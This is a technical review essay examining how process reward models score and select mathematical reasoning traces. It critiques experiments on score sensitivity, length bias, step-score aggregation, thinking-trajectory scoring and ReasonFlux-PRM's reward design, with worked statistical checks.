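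Lin and colleagues' training experiment includes a change of generator. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward model on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from other language models, then used each to score eight answers by a Gemma-2B student to each of a new set of prompts. They paired the best and worst of the eight as preference data for further training. The student started with a 10.1% win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. After two rounds, it reached 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one. This is consistent with the explicit model's greater accuracy on unfamiliar data, though at this size it was also more accurate on data like its training data (77.5% against 74.8%).

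In both experiments the student wrote its own candidates. In distillation, a student learns from the traces of another model, usually a much stronger one whose steps the student might be unable to continue. Success-rate labels from a weak completer differ most from those of a strong completer on such steps.

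## What a reward model's score responds to

Several teams have looked for the features of the text that make a reward model lose accuracy on a new generator's traces. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't identify those features, so the teams edit a trace or its question, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the score changes.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four released reward models on altered questions and solutions. Two were PRMs from the company Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The others, a PRM and an outcome reward model, came from the open-source project RLHFlow. For the PRMs, a solution's score was the score of its last step. The team deleted the question, swapped it for another problem's question, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also removed the first half of the solution's steps,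 the last half, or everything except the boxed answer.

One experiment measured the absolute change in the smaller Skywork model's scores when the question or solution was altered, using 32 solutions per question from a small Qwen2.5-Math model. Deleting the question generally changed scores least, swapping it had a moderate effect, and changing its numbers had the largest effect of the three, especially on GSM8K. Among the cuts to the solution, leaving only the answer changed scores most, and removing the last half often changed them more than removing the first.

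Xu and colleagues also tested whether the edits changed how the reward model ranked solutions to the same question. They drew 4 to 32 solutions per question from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on MATH500 and the harder OlympiadBench, and compared each new ranking with the original using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Removing the question changed the ranking least at every sample size, and this correlation rose with more solutions. Removing the first half of the steps lowered the correlation significantly, and swapping the question also disturbed the ranking.

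The figures below are best-of-N accuracies averaged over four mathematical benchmarks, with 16 candidates for the Qwen generator and 8 for a much weaker Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. (They are plain averages of the benchmark scores, because two of the averages printed in the paper don't match its own rows.)

| What the reward model received | Qwen, Skywork 1.5B | Qwen, Skywork 7B | Llama, outcome model | Llama, PRM |
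|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| No question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps missing | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of steps missing | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Another problem's question | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

For the Llama generator, deleting the question reduces the benefit of selection by roughly a quarter. With the outcome model, the loss is as large as from deleting the first half of the working. Xu and colleagues describe the loss from deleting the question as minor throughout, which is fair for the Qwen generator, though selection adds only 2 or 3 points there to begin with.

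### Why a missing question might not matter

Xu and colleagues infer that reward models mostly assess whether a solution is internally consistent, and much less whether it answers the question. The deletion result alone can't establish this, because a competent human marker might respond to the deletion in much the same way. Many solutions restate the problem in their opening lines, so deleting the question may only remove a second copy. A marker can also spot many errors without the question, such as "12 × 7 = 94", which is wrong whatever the numbers stand for.

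The natural control is to delete both the question and the solution's restatement of it. Xu and colleagues deleted the question in one test and the opening steps in another, so one copy of the question could remain each time. Their results for changed numbers and swapped questions also don't show whether the reward model measures consistency or correctness. A correct solution to one problem is usually wrong for another, so its score should fall in either case.

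Cutting everything except the answer is more informative, because it can't make a right answer wrong. If the reward model could solve the problem itself, its score would barely change. If it couldn't, the cut removes most of the evidence the score was based on, so a large change is reasonable, but the score then depends on how much working the response shows.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that some reward models really do ignore the question, though others don't. They paired solutions from ProcessBench with unrelated questions. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM typically lowered its score by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B mostly left the score high. Restatement can't explain the high scores, because a solution that restates its own problem makes the mismatch easier to spot. The Qwen model may have scored these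 solutions highly because it was trained to find the first wrong step, and a solution to the wrong problem may not contain one.

When Tiwari and colleagues inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, some of the Qwen model's scores fell by the full 1.0, while many others hardly moved. The Skywork model's score changes were more spread out and smaller overall.

A reward model may need to see the question when a filter compares scores across many problems, even if it doesn't for best-of-N. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested reward models on assistant responses after replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." Responses to the same original prompt still got similar scores, so something in the responses themselves affected the average score for each prompt, but it had little to do with quality. With the real prompts, a prompt's average score had a correlation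 of between 0.40 and 0.58 with its average human rating. With the fixed instruction, the correlation was never higher than 0.15 and went as low as −0.03.

### Longer steps

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how the length of a solution step affects its score. They lengthened steps without changing their meaning or correctness, either by duplicating text or by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 reword them. The longer versions consistently scored higher.

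To correct for this, they trained an extra module to estimate how much of the score comes from length and wordy style, then subtracted that estimate and a penalty proportional to length from the score. They tested the correction on a Qwen2.5-Math PRM by choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The chosen solutions became 38% shorter on average, and accuracy over two benchmarks rose from 59.5% to 61.7%, so at least some of the extra length that the uncorrected model rewarded was useless.

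Tiwari and colleagues, by contrast, found that both PRMs' scores changed by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of solutions when GPT-4o rephrased them, or added and removed redundant wording. They suggest that these models have largely overcome the length bias of older reward models.

The two teams may disagree partly about what counts as a small change. In the earlier example of sources A and B, a gap of 0.05 between the mean scores was enough for A to dominate the selected set. A consistent shift of that size would fit within Tiwari and colleagues' range, but their changes centre near zero and so are not evidence of such a shift. The two teams also edited different solutions by different methods. Length bias probably varies considerably between reward models and between kinds of padding.

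### Wrong steps that score well

Most of the edits so far test whether the score changes when correctness doesn't. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite failure, which they call overcredit bias, where a step is wrong but the score stays high. On PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95.4% of correct steps but also 69.3% of incorrect ones.

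Their explanation starts with an imbalance in the training labels. In the human-labelled PRM800K set, 73.1% of step labels are positive even though only 14.2% of whole solutions are correct, because a failed solution usually contains many good steps before its first mistake. Training on these labels with step-level cross-entropy then biases a model towards scoring unclear steps as right. Imbalance is probably not the only cause, since the false-positive rate only fell to 67.0% when the team fine-tuned the Qwen model on matched right and wrong steps with the ordinary loss.

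Their own method, PRISM, also changes the loss. Each training pair holds two possible next steps after the same problem and earlier steps, and the Bradley–Terry loss trains the model to score the right one higher. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. The team made many more by treating a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step, on the grounds that it comes too early. They trained on the easier pairs first. The false-positive rate fell to 47.1%, but the share of right steps accepted also fell, from 95.4% to 87.3%.

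The retrained model is stricter, which helps only in some cases, and this trade brought no clear gain on ProcessBench. By the last reported round of training, the combined score fell from 77.2 to 77.0 on the MATH problems and from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that strictness is worth the price in best-of-N selection. Suppose a fraction $p$ of solutions are right, the reward model passes all of them, and it also passes a fraction $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. As the number of candidates grows, accuracy approaches

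$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha},$$

which stays below 1 however many candidates there are. Rejecting right solutions only means that more samples are needed. A filter that keeps every passing trace has the same ceiling on its purity, but rejected right traces cost it more. They are lost as training data, and if most of them come from one generator, the filter has also changed the mix of generators.

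In PRISM, a later step used as a negative example may be true, as when a solution writes down the roots of a quadratic before simplifying it. Training on such pairs could lower the scores of any generator that skips routine algebra. PRISM's Bradley–Terry loss also does not fix the absolute level of the scores. Agrawal and colleagues treat that level as a nuisance, which makes sense for ranking next steps, but a filter that pools traces from several generators depends on it.

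The team tested PRISM on 100 MATH-500 problems using Qwen generators, which they considered within the reward model's distribution, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which they considered outside it. PRISM beat the original Qwen PRM on both, in best-of-N selection and in guided search, where the reward model scores partial solutions as the generator writes them. The best-of-N gains were especially large for Llama. These results are encouraging evidence of transfer, but with only 100 problems, a single problem changes accuracy by a full percentage point, and Llama's solutions may simply have contained more errors for a stricter model to catch. As in the earlier transfer tests, all candidates for a given problem came from one generator.

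### The same step scores, combined differently

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026; not the Zheng who is first author of *CoLD*) measured how often changing the rule for combining step scores changes which solution ranks first. It used stored sets of 32 solutions per problem from GSM8K and MATH-500. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview wrote all the solutions, and seven reward models scored them.

The main comparison is between the product of the step scores and their geometric mean, which is the product of $T$ scores raised to the power $1/T$. If someone deletes step $k$ and the other scores stay the same, the two rules change by

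$$\Delta \log(\text{product}) = -\log s_k, \qquad \Delta \log(\text{geometric mean}) = \frac{\bar{a} - \log s_k}{T-1},$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the original average of the log scores. The first is positive for any step that scored below 1, so deleting almost anything helps. The second is positive only if the deleted step scored below the solution's own geometric mean. In Zheng's example, the steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Deleting the 0.7 raises the product by 43%, from 0.454 to 0.648, and the geometric mean by 5%, from 0.821 to 0.865.

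In practice, the remaining steps have to be scored again after a solution is shortened, and a gap in the argument may lower their scores. Zheng therefore added a shortened, rescored solution to each set and counted how often the top choice changed. It changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean for all seven reward models on both benchmarks, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The difference was much smaller for the Qwen PRM, at 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

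Rescoring does detect some gaps in reasoning. Deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one, again in all 14 combinations. The two kinds of deletion mostly came from different questions, which may explain part of the difference, but the result is still evidence that these scores measure more than fluency.

Among unedited solutions, selecting by the product of the Qwen PRM's scores and selecting by their geometric mean gave different solutions on 121 of 500 GSM8K problems and 216 of 500 MATH-500 problems. Accuracy hardly differed. Both rules got 447 right on GSM8K, and on MATH-500 the product got 372 and the geometric mean 369. Either rule would therefore work for choosing answers, but in a training set, switching rules would change the trace the student sees for 43% of the MATH-500 problems, and answer accuracy gives no reason to prefer one set over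 the other. In a separate check covering three of the reward models, most human raters had no preference in 374 of 420 comparisons between naturally selected solutions.

### Surface differences between generators

These effects matter more when two generators fill the pool, because the generators can differ systematically in the features that these experiments varied. Layout also affects how solutions are split into steps before scoring. *PRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with PRMs, notes that splitting at markers such as "Step" works poorly for models that weren't trained to write them. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) reports that splitting at blank lines cuts long reasoning into a great many steps that don't make sense individually. Its remedy was to replace every line break with a space and have a language model divide the text again. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025)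 makes the broader criticism that fixed splitting rules impose an artificial structure on reasoning.

Suppose generators A and B solve the same problems equally well, but A writes a few long, fully explained steps and B writes many short ones. If the reward model favours long steps, each of A's steps scores higher, and multiplying the step scores helps A again because it has fewer of them. But if A's explanations contain more blank lines, the splitting rule may divide them into more steps than B's, and multiplying then lowers A's score. A third generator that often hits its output limit would lose points for missing endings, even if every step it wrote was sound. A gap between mean scores can therefore come from formatting, and its direction can depend on the splitting rule and how the step scores are combined.

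None of these experiments rewrote one generator's traces in the style of another, which would be the direct test. Developers could give both sets the same step divisions and similar wording, check that the reasoning hadn't changed, and score them again. Any part of the score gap that disappeared would have come from presentation, while the rest could reflect a difference in reasoning or a feature the rewriting missed.

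## A process reward model scores traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini

For each problem, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long, exploratory thinking trajectory full of false starts and second attempts, then a short, organised final response. Developers usually train the student model on both, but most process reward models were trained on solutions that look like final responses.

In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well process reward models (PRMs) score thinking trajectories. They used s1K, a set of 1,000 problems with traces from both DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. They scored every trace with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the larger of two PRMs from Alibaba's Qwen team. To do this, they split each trace into steps at blank lines and averaged the step scores.

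The scores for R1's and Gemini's thinking trajectories overlap heavily, but R1's average is higher and its upper tail is longer, reaching past 0.6. The two distributions separated more clearly when the reward model scored only the final responses. Zou and colleagues conclude that existing process reward models often distinguish poorly between good and bad thinking trajectories.

### How much overlap to expect

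That conclusion only follows if one generator's traces are much better than the other's. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, built s1K and had a language model grade the traces against reference solutions. It judged 53.6% of Gemini's traces correct and 63.0% of R1's. Now imagine a perfect judge of correctness that gives 1 to every correct trace and 0 to every wrong one. The AUC (the chance that an R1 trace outscores a Gemini one) would be

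$$0.5 + \frac{0.630 - 0.536}{2} = 0.547.$$

So a flawless reward model would also produce scores that overlap almost completely. If the scores had separated cleanly, the reward model would have been responding to something besides correctness, which could be a real difference in reasoning quality or just layout. The clearer separation on final responses could also come from either one.

Averaging may also explain part of that separation. If every step in a 100-step trajectory scores 0.9, changing one score to zero lowers the mean to 0.891. In an 8-step final response, the same change lowers the mean to 0.788. An error that the reward model detects equally well in both texts therefore lowers the short text's score about twelve times as much.

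Comparing whole distributions also ignores that both generators answered the same problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R1 scores 0.05 higher on average, that scores vary between problems with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that all other variation has a standard deviation of 0.03 per trace. A random R1 trace would then outscore a random Gemini trace 63% of the time. But a developer who kept the higher-scoring trace for each problem would choose R1's 88% of the time, even though the two distributions overlap heavily. Zou and colleagues don't report a problem-by-problem comparison.

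### Four reward models choose the training data

The second experiment tested PRMs as a way to select training data. Muennighoff and colleagues had collected 59,000 Gemini traces, from which they selected s1K. Zou and colleagues scored all 59,000 with four PRMs, again using the mean, and took each PRM's top 1,000 as a training set. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each set with the same settings and compared the results with one model trained on 1,000 random traces and another trained on s1K. In a further run, the 72-billion-parameter PRM ranked the traces by their final responses alone.

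The tests were two years of AIME (an American school mathematics competition), MATH500, and GPQA Diamond (198 doctoral-level science questions). The last column below gives the total number of correct answers, calculated from the percentages.

| Training set chosen by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Correct out of 743 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% | 419 |
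| Math-Shepherd 7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% | 410 |
| Skywork 7B | 13.3% | 13.3% | 71.8% | 37.9% | 440 |
| Qwen 7B | 26.7% | 20.0% | 73.2% | 39.4% | 455 |
| Qwen 72B | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% | 477 |
| Qwen 72B, final responses only | 36.7% | 26.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% | 485 |
| s1K curation | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% | 491 |

Zou and colleagues write that all the PRM-selected sets did significantly worse than s1K, but the results for the 72B model don't support this. Students trained on its selections matched those trained on s1K on AIME 2024 and fell one problem short on AIME 2025. One problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and 6.7 points on the AIME 2025 set, which has only 15. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ problems is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 8.6 points for a score of 10 out of 30.

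MATH500 can detect smaller differences. The standard error of the gap between two students there is about 2.7 points, if we treat their results as independent:

| Reward model | Shortfall against s1K on MATH500 | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 11.0 points | 4.0 |
| Skywork 7B | 7.0 points | 2.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 5.6 points | 2.1 |
| Qwen 72B | 1.8 points | 0.7 |

So the claim holds for Math-Shepherd and Skywork, is borderline for the smaller Qwen model, and fails for the larger one. Over all four tests, the student trained on the 72B model's set gave 14 fewer correct answers than the student trained on s1K, with a standard error of about 17.

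The 72B model's set beat the random one on all four tests and gave 58 more correct answers, a difference of over three standard errors. Math-Shepherd's set didn't beat the random one on any test, though it was only 9 answers behind in total. It is therefore too strong to conclude from this experiment that existing PRMs can't select thinking trajectories, since the 72B model did.

These standard errors understate the uncertainty a bit. They account for which problems are in the test, but not for variation between random draws or training runs, and there was apparently only one of each per set. Muennighoff and colleagues also warn that scores can change significantly between evaluation runs, even with the same random seed and no sampling. Changing the batch size causes tiny numerical differences, which can lead to a different answer after thousands of words of reasoning. In their experiments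 with a larger student, training on the full pool gave 53.3% on AIME 2024 and training on s1K gave 50.0%. Their 95% interval for the difference runs from −13.3 to 20.0 points.

The same noise affects the comparison between thinking trajectories and final responses. Ranking by final responses gave 8 more correct answers out of 743. Zou and colleagues treat this as support for their view that existing PRMs are better suited to final responses. The difference is in the direction they expect, but it is so small that it could easily be chance.

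### Choosing traces also chose the problems

Muennighoff and colleagues collected one Gemini trace per question. A reward model that picks 1,000 traces from this pool therefore also picks 1,000 questions, and the student's accuracy depends on both.

Zou and colleagues' score comparison uses R1 and Gemini traces for the same problems, while their selection test uses only Gemini traces and varies the problems. A reward model's weak ability to tell R1 traces from Gemini traces therefore can't explain a bad choice among Gemini traces.

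It also makes s1K a peculiar baseline. Most of its curation was automatic, although Zou and colleagues call it human-curated, and nearly all of the curation concerned the questions. Muennighoff and colleagues first removed failed requests and badly formatted text, which cut 59,029 examples to 51,581. They then dropped every question that a 7-billion or 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve, which left 24,496. They filled most of the final set by repeatedly picking a subject at random and drawing a question from it. The draw strongly favored long traces, with each question half as likely to come up as the one with the next longer trace.

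Muennighoff and colleagues took the other 384 examples from sources they considered good enough to skip the random draw. Their published algorithm selects correct solutions to AIME and GPQA questions, and correct, unusually long solutions to MATH questions. The student's four tests come from the same three families. This similarity gave s1K an advantage that no reward model had, though it wasn't cheating, because Muennighoff and colleagues screened out questions that overlapped with their own test sets.

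Correctness played little part in the selection of s1K's traces. Nearly half of its Gemini traces are wrong, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept them on purpose because they cared more about capturing the reasoning process. Using a reward model to select only flawless traces would therefore serve a different goal from s1K's.

The choice of questions can greatly affect results even without a reward model. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter student on 1,000 random traces that had passed the formatting checks. It scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0% for the s1K student, and 90.6% on MATH500, compared with 93.0%. A student trained on examples chosen only for variety scored 26.7% on AIME. If a student trained on a PRM-selected set scores between the random and s1K students, the set may therefore have good traces on less useful questions, or mediocre traces on good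 ones.

Muennighoff and colleagues use the length of a trace as a sign of how difficult its question is. But among attempts at the same question, the long ones tend to be those that went wrong. When they resampled a student model's answers until each one fit a length limit, accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect that the short attempts were on the right track from the start. A reward model that gives low scores to backtracking could therefore be right about attempts at one question and still, in a pool with one trace per question, fill the training set with easy questions.

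Two controls would help. The reward model could choose from the 24,496 hard questions under the same subject lottery. Or it could keep s1K's questions and pick the R1 or the Gemini trace for each. The second needs no new traces, since Zou and colleagues had already scored both sets, but they report neither. (They also list curated sets from both generators without saying which one trained the s1K student. It was probably Gemini's, which matches the rest of the selection test.)

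### Why thinking trajectories are hard to score

There are good reasons to believe reward models have trouble scoring thinking trajectories, although the selection test can't show this. Zou and colleagues point to branching, where the reasoning model goes back and tries another route, and to weaker coherence between steps.

One of the paper's examples is a problem about the percentage error in the energy stored by two capacitors in series. In the thinking trajectory, the model combines the two capacitors' errors as the square root of a sum of squares and gets 4.33 picofarads. It then considers whether another method would be cleaner, adds the errors directly to get 6 picofarads, and continues with that value. The final response contains only the second calculation. Both ways of combining errors are legitimate conventions, so the abandoned calculation isn't wrong, but it contributes nothing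 to the answer. Whether it should get a high score depends on whether the score is meant to measure correctness or usefulness.

In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had graduates in the relevant subjects annotate long traces from R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ. The annotators found 27% of the sections redundant. About 68% of the passages in which a model reconsidered its work didn't lead to the right answer.

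Thinking trajectories are thus a kind of response shift, and an awkward one because the shift occurs within a single output. R1 writes both the thinking and the final response, but its thinking would still be out of distribution for a reward model trained only on its final responses.

The Qwen PRMs' training recipe made this worse. Zhang and colleagues built the training data from solutions by Qwen's own mathematical models and deleted every step after the first wrong one. They reasoned that a step's validity no longer matters after an error, and that keeping such steps might confuse the reward model. This is sensible for short solutions, which rarely recover from a mistake, but it left the reward model with no training examples of steps that follow an error, including corrections. If a thinking trajectory makes an early mistake and later recovers, most of its text is of a kind absent from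 the training data.

*Beyond the First Error* tests this directly. Its two test sets contain only solutions with correct final answers. In one set every step is right, while in the other the solution makes mistakes and then corrects them. The figures are the share of solutions that each PRM judged correct:

| Reward model | No mistakes | Mistakes later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 98% | 88% |
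| Skywork 7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 79% | 27% |

A filter built on Math-Shepherd would discard nearly three quarters of the solutions that recovered from an error. That is a serious defect, because recovering from errors is a large part of what developers hope to teach with these traces. The three models also rank in the same order in Zou and colleagues' selection test and on ProcessBench, where Zhang and colleagues report averages of 73.5, 42.1 and 31.5, so the higher-ranked models may just be better in general.

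### Labels for the steps after a mistake

*Beyond the First Error* proposes two rules for labelling what comes after an error. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a sound new approach, counts as right. An invented example shows the difference from the older practice:

| Step | Stop at the first error | With the two rules |
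|---|---|---|
| 15 × 14 = 200 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Adding 10 gives 210 | Deleted | Wrong (propagation) |
| Check: 15 × 14 is really 210 | Deleted | Right (cessation) |
| Adding 10 gives 220 | Deleted | Right |

The arithmetic in the second step is correct, and the step is wrong only because it relies on an earlier error. The labels also affect how to combine the step scores. If a reward model reproduced them exactly, this trace's minimum and product would both be 0, its mean would be 0.5, and its last step's score would be 1. *Beyond the First Error* uses the last step's score, which suits picking correct answers. It is less clearly suited to filtering data, because a trace that digresses for twenty pages before ending well scores as high as a direct one.

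Applying the rules requires a capable model. *Beyond the First Error* used OpenAI's o1 to label the steps, and human checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's labels but only 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of 82.8 on individual steps of long solutions, compared with 76.8 for the Qwen 7B model. The Qwen model erred mainly by being too lenient, and over a third of the steps it accepted were wrong.

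The evidence that the new labels themselves cause the improvement is weaker. In one comparison, the team trained on the same solutions but cut each one off at its first error. In best-of-64 selection on MATH500, accuracy was 78.0% with the truncated solutions and 79.2% with the full ones. Adding more truncated solutions to match the number of labelled steps also raised accuracy to 79.2%. On AIME 2024, the full labels still scored higher, 23.3% to 16.7%, but the difference is only two problems. Labelling past the first error clearly gets more training data out of each solution, but it is still uncertain whether it teaches the reward model anything that truncated solutions can't.

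The same work has a more convincing result on transfer between generators. The team labelled one set of Qwen-written solutions twice, once with o1 and once with completions by the Qwen model. They trained a PRM on each version and used both for best-of-64 selection on MATH500:

| Labels from | Qwen solutions | Llama solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Completions by the Qwen model | 76.0% | 43.6% |
| The o1 judge | 78.6% | 51.8% |

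With the training solutions held fixed, the judge's labels improved results by 2.6 points on the familiar generator and 8.2 on the new one. This would be expected if completion labels depend on the completer, though Llama's solutions also leave more room for improvement, which could explain some of the difference. Completion labels also become less reliable as solutions get longer. When a Qwen and a Llama model labelled the same 1,000 solutions, they agreed on 79% of the steps overall, and agreement fell as the number of steps rose.

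### Finding errors in long traces

He and colleagues turned their annotated traces into a benchmark, DeltaBench, which tests whether a model can find the errors in them. It has 1,236 traces that average 4,418 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. GPT-4 grouped the steps into about 16 sections per trace, each covering one sub-task, to avoid the small pieces that splitting at blank lines produces.

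The PRMs did badly on DeltaBench. Qwen 7B had an F1 of 29.2 and Qwen 72B had 26.4, while two Skywork models scored about 3 and 2. GPT-4-turbo, prompted to list the faulty sections, got the best result of any model tested, 40.8. The 72B PRM scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, which has shorter solutions, but the two benchmarks compute F1 differently, so the size of the drop isn't meaningful. However, the larger Qwen model beats the smaller one on ProcessBench and loses to it on DeltaBench.

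Some of the failure comes from the cut-off, the score below which a section is flagged as an error. He and colleagues didn't trust cut-offs from benchmarks of shorter solutions, so they flagged any section that scored more than one standard deviation below the reward model's average. Flagging scores below the fifth percentile instead raised the 72B model's F1 to 40.4. They think this figure overstates the model's performance because the rule makes every reward model flag a fixed share of sections.

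The PRMs look better on a measure that needs no cut-off. He and colleagues checked whether the lowest-scoring section in each trace actually contained an error. It did in 49.2% of traces for Qwen 7B, 41.1% for Qwen 72B and 31.6% for the larger Skywork model, whose F1 was only 2.2. The figure for the weakest PRM was 9.0%. So the ranking of sections within a trace can still be informative when the level of the scores is nearly useless. This is a problem for a filter that pools traces and compares their score levels, as the selection test did.

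DeltaBench also suggests that the score gap between generators could arise from the kinds of errors they make. Calculation errors account for 3.1% of R1's errors and 17.9% of QwQ's, while R1's biggest weakness is faulty logic. Most of the models tested were best at spotting calculation errors. A generator that rarely miscalculates could therefore score higher than another with just as many errors, because its errors are harder to detect. Nobody has checked whether this contributes to R1's lead over Gemini.

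### Where in the trace the trouble occurs

The mean step score is also limited on long traces because it gives a low-scoring step the same weight wherever it occurs. Two studies suggest that the step's position matters.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, marked the backtracking in 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems. Early, isolated corrections often appeared in traces that ended correctly. In wrong traces, the backtracking was more often severe, persistent and clustered towards the end. Two traces with the same number of low-scoring corrections could therefore have the same mean score but very different chances of being correct.

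However, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) finds that the first step has a disproportionate influence on the final answer in R1 and Qwen3 models, and that an error there can badly damage the reasoning that follows. The two findings are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the model repairs the early error. The same paper uses a reward model to select good first steps and continues only from those, which reduces the computation needed for generation by up to 70% without losing accuracy. So a reward model can be useful on part of a long trace even if its average score over the whole trace is hard to interpret.

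Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that a moderate length limit remained a strong baseline for completed traces, which are what a data filter receives. Zou and colleagues' selection test has no such baseline, so it can't show how closely a simple word count would have matched the 72B model's advantage over a random draw.

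## A reward model trained on thinking trajectories

Process reward models score thinking trajectories badly, partly because their training data rarely contain any. Zou and colleagues therefore trained ReasonFlux-PRM on thinking trajectories paired with their final responses. They built two versions, from Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The training traces had no step labels, so the team first had to define what makes a thinking step good.

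### Rewards for single steps

The step reward combines three scores. Alignment measures how closely a thinking step $s_t$ resembles the matching step $a_t$ of the final response:

$$r_t^{\text{align}} = \text{sim}\left(\Phi(s_t), \Phi(a_t)\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ turns text into a vector, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Thinking that resembles the final response was probably relevant. But these vectors capture topic better than correctness, so two steps that get 200 and 210 from the same sum will have nearly identical vectors. The formula also assumes that the thinking and the response have the same number of steps, which is rarely true when a trajectory is full of false starts.

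Quality is a language model's verdict on the step. The judge $J$, for which Zou and colleagues give GPT-4o as their example, receives the problem $x$, the earlier thinking steps and the whole final response $a$:

$$r_t^{\text{qual}} = J(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}, a).$$

This can rescue a useful step that looks nothing like the final response.

Coherence measures how well a step follows the one before it, compared with a set $\mathcal{N}$ of steps from unrelated trajectories:

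$$r_t^{\text{coh}} = \log \frac{\exp\left(\text{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}), \Phi(s_t))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{s' \in \mathcal{N}} \exp\left(\text{sim}(\Phi(s_{t-1}), \Phi(s'))/\tau\right)}.$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how much differences in similarity count. A change of approach tends to get a low coherence score, even if the solution would fail without it.

The step reward is a weighted average of the three, with softmax weights, which are larger for larger scores:

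$$r_t^{\text{step}} = \sum_k w_k\, r_t^k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{r_t^k}}{\sum_j e^{r_t^j}}.$$

Four invented steps show the effect:

| Step | Alignment | Quality | Coherence | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.81 |
| Wrong but on topic | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.62 |
| Sound, changes approach | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.70 |
| Sound, changes approach abruptly | 0.8 | 0.9 | −3.0 | 0.81 |

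The weighting reduces the effect of a single low score. This raises the reward for a sound step that changes direction, but also for a wrong step that stays on topic, which would get 0.53 from a plain average. In the last row, the most abrupt step gets as high a reward as the sound one, because the softmax gives almost no weight to a score of −3. Alignment can't go below −1, but coherence can go well below zero. With $\tau = 1$ and ten unrelated steps, coherence is negative for every possible step. The formula does not put the three scores on a common scale.

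These rewards do cover the steps that follow a mistake, which the Qwen PRMs' training data left out. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that PRMs do particularly badly on solutions that recover from an earlier error, which were 15.3% of its cases, and that increasing their size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters made them worse. Zou and colleagues don't report a separate result for such solutions.

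### A reward for the whole strategy

A trajectory can consist of good steps and still follow a bad plan. The trajectory-level reward is meant to catch this. GPT-4o first condenses the whole output into a template, a short list of reasoning steps. A policy model $\pi_\theta$, here Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then receives the problem and the template and writes $N = 5$ solutions that must follow it. The reward is the share of these solutions that are correct:

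$$r^{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[y^{(j)} \text{ is correct}\right].$$

This resembles the completion labels of older PRMs, with a plan in place of a partial solution, and it has a similar weakness. If the Qwen model can solve a problem 4 times in 5 without help, any harmless template earns about 0.8. The formula doesn't subtract the unaided success rate, so the score partly measures how easy the problem is. The instructions to GPT-4o also let the template include calculations and the final conclusion, so a template can reveal the answer. With five attempts, the estimate of a true success rate of one half has a standard error of 0.22.

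Zou and colleagues computed these rewards for 1,000 traces, according to their appendix, although their introduction describes a training set of 10,000. The reward model learned to predict both kinds at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{step}}\,\overline{e_t^2} + \lambda_{\text{final}}\,e_{\text{final}}^2.$$

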